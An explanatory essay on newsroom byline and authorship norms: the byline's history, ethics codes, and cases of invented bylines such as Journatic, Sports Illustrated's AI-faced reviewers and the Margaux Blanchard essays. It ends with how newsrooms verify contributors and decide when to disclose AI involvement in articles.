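# What newsroom byline and authorship norms imply for disclosing AI involvement in content

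## What a byline tells readers

A byline is the line naming the author of a published piece. Most newspapers, magazines and news websites print one on nearly every article except editorials, which give the publication's own opinion. Readers use it to learn who did the work and whom to hold responsible for errors. Generative AI, meaning software such as ChatGPT or Claude that can produce whole articles, has made both inferences less reliable. A reporter's name on a story no longer guarantees that the reporter wrote the sentences, and if software wrote them, it cannot answer a complaint. Editors therefore have to decide what to tell readers when AI helped make a piece. They start from a few written rules and a great deal of custom, nearly all of it developed for human writers.

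### From anonymous to signed journalism

For a long time most journalism had no named author, and some of it was better for that. *Anonymity and Authority*, an essay on the law and theory of anonymity, treats it as a mixed blessing. The essay cites the Federalist Papers, the 1787–88 essays defending the proposed US Constitution, as a prime example of valuable writing that anonymity made possible.

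When the American Civil War began in 1861, newspaper correspondents were still largely anonymous. Those who signed their reports used initials or pseudonyms, according to American Heritage. Readers could usually tell where the paper's editor stood on the war, even when they didn't know who had written a report. The war also made reporting a salaried occupation at the big dailies. The New York Herald alone regularly had more than forty reporters in the field, according to the American Antiquarian Society's *Civil War Reporting and Reporters*.

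A false news story helped bring about the episode that histories of the byline most often cite. In April 1863, Joseph Hooker, the general commanding the Union's Army of the Potomac, ordered the correspondents with his army to publish under their own names. He was convinced that Northern papers were printing information useful to the South. *History of the byline* (2007), a blog post that reproduces an answer from a journalism-history mailing list, recounts how he had the Herald's Edwin F. Denyse arrested and prosecuted for reporting that the army was about to take the field, even though the story was quite wrong.

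At least one scholar dates signed newspaper stories to the mid-1830s, so the mailing-list answer goes too far in crediting Hooker with inventing the byline. Hooker wanted bylines so that he would know whom to punish, not to make reporters famous.

Bylines spread slowly after the war. Editors gave them to star correspondents in the later nineteenth century because well-known names sold papers, but routine news stayed unsigned for decades more. The Times of London credited most of its reports to "Our Correspondent" or something similar until 1967, when a new editor, William Rees-Mogg, began naming reporters. By the 1970s, most British and American papers signed nearly everything except editorials.

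### Why The Economist leaves its articles unsigned

The Economist, a London weekly founded in 1843, never adopted bylines. *Storied, faceless, and stubbornly profitable* (Tani, 2026), published by the news site Semafor, reported that the weekly still had none in February 2026, when it had 1.25 million subscribers.

The Economist explains that it omits bylines partly out of tradition. Many early publications left articles unsigned or used pseudonyms so that a writer could take on different voices and a small staff could look like a large one. The editors now argue that one name would misdescribe how an article came about, because staff debate the leading articles together every week, journalists often work jointly on a piece, and editors rewrite some pieces heavily. They also hold that what someone writes is more important than who writes it. They make exceptions for special reports, which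 nearly always have a single author, and for a retiring editor's farewell editorial. The Economist also routinely names journalists in its audio and video.

Some writers at The Economist dislike working without a byline. Kluth (2008), in *Why The Economist has no bylines*, recalled that he loved the anonymity when he joined in 1997 because he felt his articles had the same chance of making the cover as anybody else's. Eleven years later, he admitted that he sometimes wished his accumulated work had earned him a name, as it does for writers at the New Yorker. A journalist who had spent 36 years on the paper wrote in The Independent's *So what's the secret of 'The Economist'?* that its writers regret having no byline, though he thought anonymity also kept egos and backstabbing in check. Tani found staff grumbling that it is harder to get on television or to be hired elsewhere. These writers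 miss recognition, and nobody in these accounts suggests that the missing name made articles less accurate or left a wronged reader with nowhere to complain.

### Credit, provenance and accountability

A byline gives the named person credit for a piece and, over the years, a reputation. It also indicates provenance, meaning who or what gathered the facts and produced the words. Finally, it names someone accountable. Accountability here means the duty of an identifiable person or publisher to answer for a piece, correct it and bear the consequences.

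Readers can be wrong about who wrote an article even when someone is accountable for it. James Wilson, the founding editor of The Economist, wrote almost all of its first issues himself, but he wrote as "we" and no individual got credit for any article. A reader who pictured a roomful of journalists was mistaken. Wilson was still accountable for the articles, because he ran the paper and could correct them.

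AI can produce a different mismatch. Suppose a reporter interviews six people, gives the notes to a language model, checks the resulting article line by line and publishes it under her own name. She is fully accountable for the article and deserves credit for the reporting, but readers will wrongly assume that she also wrote the sentences. If she had skipped the checking, the byline would look the same, but her accountability would only mean apologising later for any errors.

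For most of the twentieth century, readers could safely assume that whoever wrote an article had usually done the reporting, or at least understood it, and so was the right person to answer for it. The assumption was never perfect, as the heavy editing at The Economist shows, but it was reasonable because nobody could write eight hundred plausible words about a council meeting without knowing something about the meeting. A language model can, so confirming that a byline names a real employee no longer tells readers much about whether that person did or understood the reporting.

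### What the ethics codes require

One might expect the profession's codes of ethics to lay down what a byline means. Three of the main ones do not.

The best-known American code belongs to the Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ), which has between four and five thousand members. SPJ's *Code* (2024) reproduces the September 2014 version, which remained current until October 2026. The International Federation of Journalists (IFJ), whose members are journalists' unions, adopted its Global Charter of Ethics for Journalists at Tunis in 2019. In Britain, most newspapers and magazines have agreed by contract to follow the Editors' Code of Practice. The Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which acts as a press council, rules on complaints under that code. The table uses the 2021 text of the Editors' Code.

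| | Society of Professional Journalists, 2014 | IFJ Global Charter, 2019 | Editors' Code, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plagiarism | Forbidden; journalists must always attribute | Serious professional misconduct | No clause |
| Deception | No deliberate distortion of facts or context; undercover methods only where open ones will not yield vital information | Fair methods only; journalists declare their status, with a narrow public-interest exception; no falsified documents | No misleading or distorted material; subterfuge generally only in the public interest and where other means fail |
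| Identifying sources | Clear identification; anonymity for sources who face harm and hold information unavailable elsewhere, with an explanation to readers | Journalists report only facts whose origin they know, and protect confidential sources | A moral obligation to protect confidential sources; no general duty to name the others |
| Corrections | Prompt and prominent, with a careful explanation | Timely, explicit, complete and transparent | Prompt and with due prominence; an apology where appropriate |
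| Answering to the public | Quick replies to questions about accuracy, clarity and fairness; explanation of ethical choices | Responsibility to the public comes before responsibility to employers or the state | Editors resolve complaints in-house and cooperate with IPSO |
| Bylines | No rule | No rule | No rule |

As the bottom row shows, none of these texts requires a publication to put a byline on an article or the person named in the byline to have written it. Those norms rest on custom and on house style, the rules each publication writes for itself.

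Rules on related subjects partly cover AI involvement in content. A publication that invents a reporter has misled its readers, and a complaint about that would fit under the general clauses on distortion or misleading material. Under the IFJ's rule on origins, a journalist who gets a fact from a chatbot without a source cannot print it until she has found out where it came from. Under the 2014 SPJ text, journalists should also identify content from outside sources, whether or not anyone paid for it. That line appears among the rules on independence from advertisers and other interests, so it was presumably meant for press releases and sponsored articles. It is debatable whether a language model counts as an outside source. An editor who thinks of it as a tool, like a spell-checker, will say it doesn't, but a reader who learns that the model wrote most of the article may well disagree.

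People tend to turn first to the rule against plagiarism, which only partly fits AI. Writing for the Society of Professional Journalists' ethics committee, Lauren Bartlett urged journalists to "let their own words speak for them, rather than those of others." A ban on plagiarism protects both the writer whose words were taken and readers who believe the words are the journalist's own. When a model drafts an article, there is often no identifiable writer to wrong, but readers who believe the journalist wrote it are still mistaken. An editor who considers only the harm to the original writer will conclude that AI drafts raise no attribution problem, which seems only to hide the problem.

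The SPJ has revised its code for the sixth time since 1926 and the first time since 2014. Its board endorsed the changes on 25 September 2026, and 93% of the members who voted approved them in early October, according to the SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026). The chapter lists artificial intelligence and machine-generated content among the subjects of the revision.

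The committee had published a draft in August. The 2014 text held that neither speed nor format excuses inaccuracy. The draft added technology to that list and made journalists ethically responsible for their work whatever tools they use. Noveck (2026), in the Associated Press report *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code*, noted that the draft did not mention AI by name, so that it would not become outdated. *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026), in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), reported that the draft did not ban AI from researching, outlining or writing articles. Nicholas Diakopoulos, who runs a computational journalism laboratory at Northwestern University and advised the committee on AI, told the magazine that some journalists might be comfortable with having AI write an article from material they had gathered themselves, but that the deeper issue was that they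 must be responsible for the result. The committee's chairman warned at the time that the wording could still change before the vote.

The August sentence covers accountability but not credit or provenance. A journalist could fully comply with it by checking an AI draft carefully and correcting any errors, without ever mentioning the software. Both versions also share a general principle of transparency, which favors disclosure but does not specify what to disclose. Many newsrooms and press councils had already written their own AI rules by then, and those address disclosure more directly.

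The force of these norms depends on who can impose a penalty. The Society of Professional Journalists' *SPJ Code of Ethics* says it is a guide rather than a set of rules, and that the First Amendment prevents it from being legally enforced. An employer has more power over its staff. At The Economist, for example, journalists who break the rules on conflicts of interest can lose their jobs. IPSO's power falls between the two, since it can require a member publication to print a correction or an adverse ruling. For an American staff reporter, then, the byline rule that matters most is probably in the employer's handbook.

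### The publisher's responsibility

A publisher is responsible for what it publishes, whether or not the piece has a byline. Editorial responsibility means that a person or publisher accepts responsibility, including legal responsibility, for what is published. Someone defamed by an unsigned article can sue the company that published it. A byline identifies a reporter who is also responsible for the article, without reducing the publisher's responsibility.

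The Economist again shows how this can work without names. A research department checks every article, an editor has the final say, and an article runs only after the author or editor has dealt with all the researchers' queries. Online corrections should state what was wrong, what the paper corrected and when. Readers who cannot judge an individual writer can judge only the institution. The editors write, "As an anonymous newspaper, we have to be especially beyond reproach."

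That reasoning carries over fairly well to a house byline, which names a desk or the publication instead of a person. "By the Business Desk" is honest if the desk actually checks the piece and answers for it. But it reveals very little about how the piece was produced, and a reader cannot tell from it whether five people wrote the article or none did. Someone checking such a piece should treat the house byline as evidence of who will handle complaints, and look elsewhere for evidence of how the text was written.

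The arrangement also depends on an institution of some size, which much journalism no longer has. Noveck cites a Pew finding that about a third of journalists were freelance or self-employed in 2023. The writer of a one-person newsletter is author, editor and publisher at once, with no research department to catch a language model's fabrications. The SPJ hopes such writers will adopt its code. Liz Kelly Nelson, who founded an organisation that supports independent journalists, told CJR she was not sure how relevant the code still is, given how many people have turned away from institutional media out of distrust. She may be right about the code, but the need for someone to answer for the work is, if anything, greater when readers have only one person's name to go on.

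### Degrees of AI involvement, and what to call them

"Made with AI" covers a wide range of uses. A reporter writing about a council's vote to cut a bus route might use software to correct her spelling, transcribe the recording of the meeting, or search a long budget document for the line about buses. She might ask a model to suggest a headline or tighten a clumsy paragraph, or she might give it her notes and have it write the article, which she then edits. At the extreme, a system could turn the council's minutes into an article and publish it without anyone reading it first. A single newsroom may do several of these in a week.

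Text is AI-assisted if a person wrote it and used AI for research, transcription, editing or similar help. It is AI-drafted if an AI system produced most of its sentences, no matter who edited them later. The bus story becomes AI-drafted when the model writes it from the reporter's notes, and it stays AI-drafted even if she revises it carefully.

The distinction between AI-drafted and AI-assisted depends on who worded a piece, not on its quality. A reporter can spend three weeks on first-rate interviews and still publish an AI-drafted article, while an AI-assisted one can include a chatbot's invented statistic that the writer typed out by hand. If a writer composes a column and then accepts a model's rewrite of every paragraph, two honest editors might disagree about who wrote "most of its sentences" and classify the column differently.

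Disclosure means any statement to readers that AI was involved, whether in the byline, a label, a note or a published policy. It could go in the contributor line, which is a note crediting people who helped with a piece but are not in the byline. This note usually appears at the end of the piece.

People often confuse pseudonyms, invented bylines and ghostwriting. A pseudonym is a false name for a real person whose identity the editor knows, so that person can still answer for the work. An invented byline presents a nonexistent person as real, so it misleads readers about both who wrote the work and who is accountable for it. Ghostwriting is published under the name of someone who approved it but did not write it, and is common in op-eds, which are opinion articles by outside contributors. When an aide writes a politician's op-ed, her byline misleads readers about who wrote it but correctly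 identifies who is accountable, because she exists and can defend every line.

Anyone who doubts a byline might run the text through an AI detector, software that estimates whether an AI system produced it. The detector's false positive rate, the share of human-written texts it wrongly flags as AI, is the figure to check. At a rate of 2%, an editor who screened a thousand articles written without AI would wrongly suspect the writers of about twenty.

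## Checking that a real person stands behind the name

Even an accurate AI detector cannot show whether the person named in a byline exists. That is usually easier to establish than whether AI wrote the article, and newsrooms had rules about it long before language models. Just after the Chicago Tribune printed false bylines, its editor, Gerould Kern, said of the practice, "It has never been acceptable and will not be tolerated," according to Poynter (2012), a journalism institute's news site.

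### Journatic's false bylines

The stories came from Journatic, an outsourcing company that Brian Timpone founded in 2006. About 140 contract workers, mostly in the Philippines, gathered police blotters and public records, and more than 200 writers and editors in the United States turned them into local news. Timpone said the overseas workers earned as little as 35 cents an item. In April 2012 the Tribune announced it would invest in Journatic, hand it 22 local editions and cut about 20 of its own jobs.

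Ryan Smith, a freelancer, noticed false bylines while working on BlockShopper, Journatic's property site. He took his concerns to the public radio programme This American Life, and Sarah Koenig aired them in June in *Forgive us our Press Passes*. The false names included "Ginny Cox" and "Jay Brownstone", according to WUSF's *Three Reasons You Should Care About the Journatic Scandal* (2012). Within days they had turned up in four big papers: the Tribune, the Chicago Sun-Times, the Houston Chronicle and the San Francisco Chronicle.

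Nobody disputes that Journatic made the names up, and Timpone gave several reasons for doing so. He said that Google News required a byline, and that without aliases the same few editors' names would have appeared over and over. Homeowners who disliked reading about their property deals had also called in lawyers, and he did not want a copywriter earning $12 an hour to have to face them. He told Columbia Journalism Review (*Journatic busted for using fake bylines*, 2012) that only American editors had used the aliases, and that the stories had reached client newspapers by mistake. Smith said that writers in the Philippines had used them too, and one Filipino employee told Koenig that they had written at least one whole story, so it remains disputed who wrote what.

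At least one of these bylines had a real writer behind it. The San Francisco Chronicle found that a single contributor had filed 32 articles as "Jake Barnes", the narrator of a Hemingway novel, and another 105 under his own name, Poynter reported. That contributor could have answered for the Barnes articles, but the newspaper had to search its own pages to identify him, and a homeowner who called asking for Barnes would not have reached him.

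Journatic dropped the aliases once This American Life started asking about them, and Timpone promised his staff an ethics code. The Houston Chronicle apologised to readers. The Sun-Times ended its contract at once, and GateHouse, a newspaper chain, said it would stop using the company at 28 papers, though it complained mostly about the time it spent fixing errors. The Tribune suspended Journatic only on 13 July, after allegations that a freelancer had plagiarised parts of an article and fabricated quotes, as TheWrap's *Chicago Tribune Suspends Journatic as Editorial Director Quits* reported. Kern called those "the most egregious sins in journalism", according to Poynter (2012), which suggests that he considered false bylines less serious. The Tribune's newsroom then took back local coverage, and by September the paper had cut the number of local editions by about half, Poynter noted. Presumably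 it could not afford to replace Journatic's output with its own reporters.

### Sports Illustrated's product reviewers

Eleven years later, in November 2023, the technology site Futurism reported that Sports Illustrated had published product reviews by authors Futurism could not trace. One of them, Drew Ortiz, had a profile describing a life spent largely outdoors. Bauder (2023) reports in *Sports Illustrated found publishing AI generated stories, photos and authors*, written for the Associated Press, that Futurism found Ortiz's portrait for sale on a website of AI-generated faces.

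AdVon Commerce, an outside company that supplied the reviews, had invented the reviewers. Staff at another publisher, Gannett, were the first to raise concerns, when reviews appeared on USA Today's website under names that did not seem to belong to real people. Futurism traced AdVon's work from there to Sports Illustrated and later published a longer investigation, whose text downes.ca reproduces. One AdVon worker described choosing from a stock of ready-made biographies and pictures, and picking a different "writer" for a basketball product than for a yard game.

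When Futurism questioned the Arena Group, which ran Sports Illustrated, the authors disappeared from the site without explanation. In a statement that Poynter printed in full, Arena then blamed its supplier AdVon for having writers use a "pen or pseudo name in certain articles to protect author privacy". Arena condemned the practice and said it was removing the reviews and had ended the partnership. It did not announce any new check on the authors its suppliers offered.

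Accounts differ on whether humans or AI wrote the reviews. AdVon assured Arena that humans had written and edited every one, and later told Futurism that Sports Illustrated was not among the clients for which it used AI. But one of Futurism's sources said the content was "absolutely AI-generated", and an AdVon insider described staff generating an article and then polishing it. A training video showed a yoga-mat review by "Damon Ward", another of the Sports Illustrated names, with its source recorded as "AI". That review was for Yoga Journal, however, so the video is strong evidence about AdVon's methods but weaker evidence about what Sports Illustrated published.

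AdVon never denied that the names were false or that software had made the portraits, and that is enough to settle the byline question. Even if humans wrote every article, AdVon had still invented writers and given them biographies and AI portraits, as Futurism's reporter observed in a passage quoted by Defector. Someone choosing a volleyball would still have believed that an outdoorsman called Drew Ortiz was recommending one. Privacy doesn't explain the biographies, because a false name is enough to protect a writer. Ortiz's biography, about camping and his parents' farm, was there to make readers trust the advice. Two AdVon workers told Futurism that they had never handled the products.

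Vincent, who directs the journalism ethics programme at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, reaches much the same view in *Authenticity In The AI Content Era Will Not Come Cheap*. He regards the false claim of authorship as the real failure and the synthetic-sounding prose as a lesser problem. If Futurism's sources are right, readers were also misled about where the text came from, which makes the deception worse, but the case against the bylines doesn't depend on that.

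### Margaux Blanchard and the Business Insider essays

Nobody has established who invented Margaux Blanchard. In August 2025 a freelancer using that name offered Jacob Furedi, the editor of Dispatch, a new long-form publication, a story about Gravemont, a former mining town in Colorado where investigators supposedly trained on human remains. Furedi could find no trace of the town. Blanchard answered that "Gravemont doesn't advertise itself" and that she had pieced the story together partly from public records requests. He asked to see the requests. She did not respond to that and told him how many days she wanted to spend in the town.

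Gravemont does not exist. Furedi alerted Press Gazette, a British trade publication. Its article *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles* (Tobitt, 2025) reported that at least six outlets had published Blanchard since April: Wired, Business Insider, SFGate, Index on Censorship, Naked Politics and Cone Magazine. Most of the pieces named and quoted people whom Press Gazette could not find, such as a Chicago wedding officiant said to specialise in ceremonies on gaming platforms.

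Wired had already found Blanchard out. It ran her feature about couples marrying inside Minecraft in May and took it down two weeks later, but its note said only that the article did not meet its editorial standards, which gave other editors no warning about her. City AM's *Mass hallucinations* recounts that she was still pitching on 21 July, this time a piece on silent raves for a London newspaper. In August she sent Furedi a link to her SFGate article as proof of her experience. A franker note in May might have spared several of these publications some embarrassment.

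Wired was much more forthcoming after the exposure. Tobitt reports in *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’* that its managers admitted the feature had not had a proper fact-check or a final edit by a senior editor, both of which first-time contributors should generally get. Index on Censorship said it was reviewing its processes. Naked Politics apologised to readers and said the experts in the piece were probably false or unverifiable.

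Business Insider took down Blanchard's two personal essays within two and a half hours of Press Gazette's inquiry, then searched its archive. By early September it had removed at least 34 more pieces under 13 bylines, according to The Daily Beast's *Top News Site Deletes Dozens of Articles After AI Scam Probe*. The editor-in-chief told staff that the concerns were about "the authors' identity or veracity" and that the site had "bolstered" its verification, but readers were not given the details. The page for each removed essay now has one sentence saying the essay did not meet the site's standards.

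The Daily Beast found several problems with the essays. "Tim Stevensen" had two daughters and a son in one essay, but only sons in another four months later. A photograph supposedly of him with his daughters showed a different man, who had written for a British paper. The house another author presented as their Texas home was a new one for sale in Dallas. One of the names matched a real Nigerian author with books on Amazon. He told the Washington Post that he had written no article for any platform and that someone had compromised his email, but his X account had posted the essay in August, according to *Digging into the fake Business Insider bylines* (Roush, 2025).

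AI's role in these cases is less certain than the headlines suggested. Wired concluded that Blanchard's feature was an AI fabrication, and Index on Censorship concluded that its own article appeared to be one. The Daily Beast ran the Business Insider essays through detection software, which did not flag them as written word for word by AI. Business Insider said it removed them because it doubted who the authors were and whether the stories were true, and those reasons hold whether or not AI was involved.

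### When a false name is acceptable

Journalism has long allowed some bylines that don't give the writer's real name. In 2009 the eleven-year-old Malala Yousafzai wrote a diary for the BBC's Urdu service as "Gul Makai", because the Taliban were closing girls' schools where she lived. The Economist's column on British politics is called Bagehot, after an editor who died in 1877, and keeps the name when the writer changes. Poynter uses the byline "Poynter Staff" and explains on that byline's author page that it means several reporters contributed or that the piece gives the staff's view.

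In each case, as with any pseudonym, the publication's editors knew which real people had written the words. There was a reason for using the name that readers would accept if they heard it, and readers could tell from a note or a familiar convention that the name was not an ordinary one. The name also carried no false credentials. A writer in hiding may call herself a teacher only if she is one, and she may not claim a doctorate she doesn't have or use a stranger's photograph.

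Journatic comes closest to meeting these conditions. Protecting badly paid copywriters from angry lawyers is a respectable motive, but a line reading "the writer's name has been withheld" would have protected them. Instead, the papers used the byline Jay Brownstone, and the San Francisco Chronicle had to investigate to learn who Jake Barnes was. The newspaper needs to know the writer's identity, even if the supplier already does, because readers complain to the newspaper. AdVon's reviewers fail to meet the conditions on their credentials alone.

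Blanchard might conceivably be a real person using a false name, but no editor knew who she was.

### An AI persona with a woman's name and face

Klara Indernach is a harder case. Since 2023 Express, a tabloid site in Cologne, has published AI-drafted articles under that name, with a portrait that The Audiencers' *Bringing AI to a 400 year old media group* describes as "a blond and blue eyed young woman". Her initials play on KI, the German abbreviation for artificial intelligence, and Express explains on the author page that the name stands for texts produced with AI. Its parent company has hardly hidden her either, and World of Print covered the group's strategy in 2023 under the headline *AI and robot writer Klara key to Kölner Stadt-Anzeigers future*.

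So the most important difference between Klara and Drew Ortiz is that anyone who looks Klara up learns she isn't a real person. The publisher also takes responsibility for the articles and can correct them. A defender might add that regular readers already know Klara isn't real, much as readers of The Economist know that Bagehot is dead.

But a living columnist writes Bagehot, and nobody's identity needs protecting in Klara's case. The defence therefore depends entirely on disclosure, and readers who see a woman's name on the article have to click to find it. CNET, a technology site, had the same weakness when it attributed AI-drafted explainers to "CNET Money Staff" and readers had to click on the byline to learn about the software. Klara's byline is worse in one way because, unlike a desk's name, it suggests a particular person. Readers who come across the article in a search result or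 screenshot, without the author page, see only the invented byline.

A human name and face add no true information to an AI-drafted article. An editor who wants a recognisable label for such work can use a byline that openly names a machine, with much less risk of misleading anyone. If the publication insists on a persona, "AI-generated" needs to appear beside the name every time.

### Checking an unknown contributor

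Editors who dealt with Blanchard have described enough of what they did to show which checks are worth the trouble.

| Check | What happened with Blanchard | How a false contributor can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Payment details | Raised the alarm at Wired, but only after publication; Index on Censorship and Naked Politics paid her | Forged identity papers and an online payment account in the false name |
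| Live video call | None of these editors mentions trying one | Switching to voice at the last minute, or sending a stand-in |
| Tracing the people quoted | Exposed her to one magazine editor before commissioning, and to Press Gazette later | Attributing plausible quotes to real experts, or writing essays that quote nobody |
| Asking for reporting records | Helped expose her at Dispatch | Forging the records |
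| Reading earlier work | Doctored PDFs exposed her to one editor; her later bylines in well-known outlets made her look genuine | Getting published once |
| AI detector | Missed her: two tools at Wired judged the copy probably human | Nothing needed if the tool is wrong |

Tracing the people quoted is the best of these checks because it tests the reporting as well as the reporter's identity. It is also quick. An editor at a long-form magazine, puzzled by Blanchard's vague answers, rejected her pitch and, to be kind, invented an example of the kind of source the editor had wanted. Blanchard replied with a promise to interview the invented source and several other people. A quick Google search showed that those other people did not exist either.

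Looking people up is not enough, though, because some false contributors quote real people. In 2025, Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor at The Local, a Toronto magazine, nearly commissioned a freelancer called Victoria Goldiee. He wrote to a doctor she claimed to have interviewed, who had never heard of her. He then wrote to people quoted in her published work. A Scottish law professor said she had never spoken to Goldiee, but that the quotation was "the sort of thing I might say". One design expert couldn't remember whether they had talked. The editor of the Scottish journal said the quotes had raised no suspicion because he would have expected those people to say such things. A plausible quote is very weak evidence that an interview took place, so editors should find the contact details themselves and ask the person quoted.

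Quoted experts can be fake too. Waugh (2026), in *Named*, listed more than 50 apparently non-existent experts who had featured over 1,000 times in British newspapers, magazines and websites. A first-person essay may quote nobody, which is perhaps why so many of the removed Business Insider pieces got past editors. A reverse image search of the author's photographs and a comparison with the author's other essays would have caught the worst of those pieces.

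Payment checks work only if contributors must prove who they are to get paid. Blanchard could not give Wired enough information for its payment system and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. City AM's editor later tracked down the author of another fabricated pitch, "Joseph Wales", and asked how he got paid under a name that didn't match his bank account. Wales, a copywriter in Nairobi, said he had bought a fake driving licence and used it to open a PayPal account. He also paid $3.99 a month for an American phone number that forwarded to Kenya. A bank account in the contributor's legal name is much better evidence, and an editor should ask for one when commissioning. A request for PayPal is only a reason to look further, since plenty of honest freelancers abroad have good reasons to prefer it.

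A video call is easy to arrange but slightly overrated as an identity check. One did expose Wales, whose portrait had shown a cheerful white man from Chicago. Goldiee agreed to a video call, then emailed ten minutes beforehand to say that she would join by phone, which should have been a warning. The Markup (2026), an American technology newsroom, interviewed a job candidate who claimed to live in Morrisville, North Carolina, and said that it felt freezing there on a day when it was 82°F. The interviewer took a screenshot and sent it to a contact at another publication that had hired someone of that name. The candidate was not the person hired there, which the call alone would not have shown.

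Finding a real person with the same name as the byline does not prove that this person wrote the article. After the outcry over its reviewers, AdVon replaced some invented names with those of people who seemed to exist. Several had close personal ties to its chief executive, and AdVon would not tell Futurism whether they had written anything. In *I'm Not That Nicole Carpenter*, Carpenter describes getting a correction request in January for a cruise-ship story she had not written. The story came from a supplier to the newspaper chain McClatchy, and most of the supplier's bylines matched the names of real journalists. The supplier's chief executive told her that the other Nicole Carpenter would change her byline, but did not answer when she asked whether that writer was real. McClatchy, which had deleted hundreds of AdVon pieces less than two years earlier, dropped this supplier too and could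 not say whether AI had written the stories.

Ben Touati left the gaming site Esports Insider in March 2026, and months later 28 casino articles appeared under his name on its German-language sites, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI articles appear under former Esports Insider writer’s byline*. Touati says he wrote none of them. An identity check would have confirmed that he is a real person, but only asking him about those articles would have exposed the problem. Anyone auditing a suspicious byline should therefore contact the named person through an independent route and ask about the piece.

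### When a false contributor costs almost nothing

The norm against invented bylines applies to AI almost unchanged, because it never depended on how the text was written. An editor can enforce it without proving that software wrote anything, which is useful given how poorly the detectors performed in the Blanchard case.

False contributors also predate ChatGPT. *Four Financial Journalists Accused of Being Fake AI-Generated Puppets* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a Press Gazette investigation of four finance writers with more than 1,000 articles between them. Some of the articles promoted a cryptocurrency venture that dates from 2017. None of the outlets that published the four writers could show that they were real. The writers often promoted clients of a publicity firm, MarketAcross, which denied that its employees operated the profiles. In September, *Tech websites remove articles after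 failing to verify journalists exist* (Waugh, 2026) raised questions about four more writers.

AI has made it easier to run false contributors. Journatic needed people to write Jake Barnes's stories, and that work limited how many such contributors anyone could run. A language model can now write a pitch that fits a particular magazine, and then the article, in minutes. One editor pointed out errors in a suspicious 3,000-word piece and received a second draft within about three hours. Publications still pay rates meant for human writers. Business Insider paid $200 to $300 for a personal essay, and Dwell, a design magazine that published Goldiee, starts at 50 cents a word. Such fees are low for a writer who has to interview ten leading designers, but very good for someone who only types a prompt.

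Editors could once treat a polished, well-aimed pitch as some evidence of a competent reporter and check only the cases that looked odd. That evidence is now almost worthless, so they have to check every newcomer before commissioning a piece. A publication with a research desk can handle the extra work. Naked Politics, which paid Blanchard £75, said that limited resources made such checks increasingly difficult for smaller outlets, and an outlet paying fees of that size probably can't afford much verification.

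Much of the harm falls on honest newcomers. Hune-Brown had put out an open call to find new writers. After weeks investigating Goldiee, he went back to the remaining pitches, suspected that a few came from promising people, and could not bring himself to look. Editors who respond by hiring only people they already know will avoid another case like Blanchard's, but they will also miss those writers. It would be fairer to publish a short list of what every first-time contributor must supply and offer a confidential route for anyone who needs a pseudonym.

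Even a contributor who passes every check may have had a model draft the piece, so the editor still has to ask how it was made.

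## Deciding which contributions to disclose and whom to credit

Once an editor knows what software did to a piece, she has to decide how much to tell readers. Newsrooms have made the same decision about human help for more than a century, mostly by habit.

### How newsrooms credit human help

Reporters who split the work on a story usually share the byline. Someone who made a few calls, or covered one part of the story from another city, gets a contributor line such as "Maria Lopez contributed reporting from Columbus." Some papers credit researchers the same way. When a newspaper prints a news agency's copy, it names the agency, and when it mixes that copy with its own reporting, it generally adds something like "with wire reports".

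Editors don't get a byline, though one may reorder the whole story, a copy editor may correct a misspelled name, and someone else often writes the headline. Readers know that newspapers have editors, so leaving them out of the byline misleads few people. Byline norms have never required a newspaper to name everyone who worked on a story, so they don't support requiring newsrooms to disclose every use of AI.

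The closest human precedent for AI drafting is the rewrite desk. For much of the twentieth century, big-city papers sent reporters known as legmen to fires, courthouses and police stations. The legmen phoned in their notes to a rewrite man in the office, who wrote the story on deadline. Some legmen hardly ever wrote a sentence for print. The story might run unsigned or under either man's name, and readers seldom learned that one man had reported it and another had written it.

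### Rick Bragg and the uncredited stringer

In June 2002 The New York Times published a story about the oystermen of Apalachicola, Florida, under the byline of Rick Bragg, a national correspondent. Bragg had visited the town briefly and written the article, but J. Wes Yoder, a freelancer working for him, had done the interviewing and reporting on the scene. The paper didn't tell readers this until May 2003, when an editors' note said Yoder should have shared the byline. The Times suspended Bragg, and he resigned within days.

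The timing was bad for Bragg because earlier that month the Times had published its long account of Jayson Blair, a reporter who had invented and plagiarised material and pretended to file from places he hadn't visited. Bragg said in his defence that national correspondents commonly relied on stringers, researchers and interns. Several colleagues replied angrily that they did their own reporting.

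The Times's stylebook already treated a dateline, the place name at the start of a story, as a guarantee that the bylined reporter had been there and supplied most of the information. In July 2003 a committee led by Allan Siegal, an assistant managing editor, called for clearer rules on bylines, datelines and stringers. The paper now routinely credits people who did substantial reporting in a shared byline or a contributor line, often with the place they reported from.

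Bragg wrote the words, but someone else gathered most of the facts. By the standard the Times applied to him, a reporter who gathers the facts herself and has a language model write the article from her notes has a better claim to her byline than he had to his, because she did the reporting that readers assume she did.

The missing credit also wronged Yoder, who lost recognition he had earned. That reason for giving credit doesn't apply to a language model, which has no career to advance, so only the readers' interest is left. Tofel, a former president of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, wrote in a 2026 newsletter that "the person who deserves the disclosure is the reader."

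### What triggers disclosure under current AI rules

Most newsrooms that have an AI policy ban generative AI for writing, according to CJR's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026). Their disclosure rules therefore apply mainly to uses the ban doesn't cover, and usually rely on an adjective to define which of those uses must be disclosed.

Bloomberg News labels AI when its journalists use it "in a significant way", its head of editorial standards told CJR. The Austin Chronicle, a small weekly in Texas, promised in September 2026 to tell readers whenever it used AI "in a meaningful way". The Asahi Shimbun, one of Japan's largest newspapers, adopted rules on 1 November that divide AI use into supporting, organising and generating. It will explain its AI use to readers when generation plays a large part, according to Media Innovation's *朝日新聞、取材・報道でのAI利用指針を策定 生成関与時は読者に説明* (2026).

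The Paris Charter on AI and Journalism, which Reporters Without Borders and 16 partner organisations issued in November 2023, has a similar threshold. It calls for disclosure alongside any content when AI has had a significant impact on its production or distribution. It also calls for each outlet to keep a public record of the AI systems it uses and has used.

A disclosure standard based on a word like "meaningful" is more useful when a newsroom gives examples. The Austin Chronicle considers transcription and translation too common to mention, and it forbids AI-written stories, headlines, social media posts and newsletter copy. Its editors still have to decide whether uses on neither list are meaningful. In research that Poynter describes, audience members appreciated concrete policies on what a newsroom would and wouldn't do.

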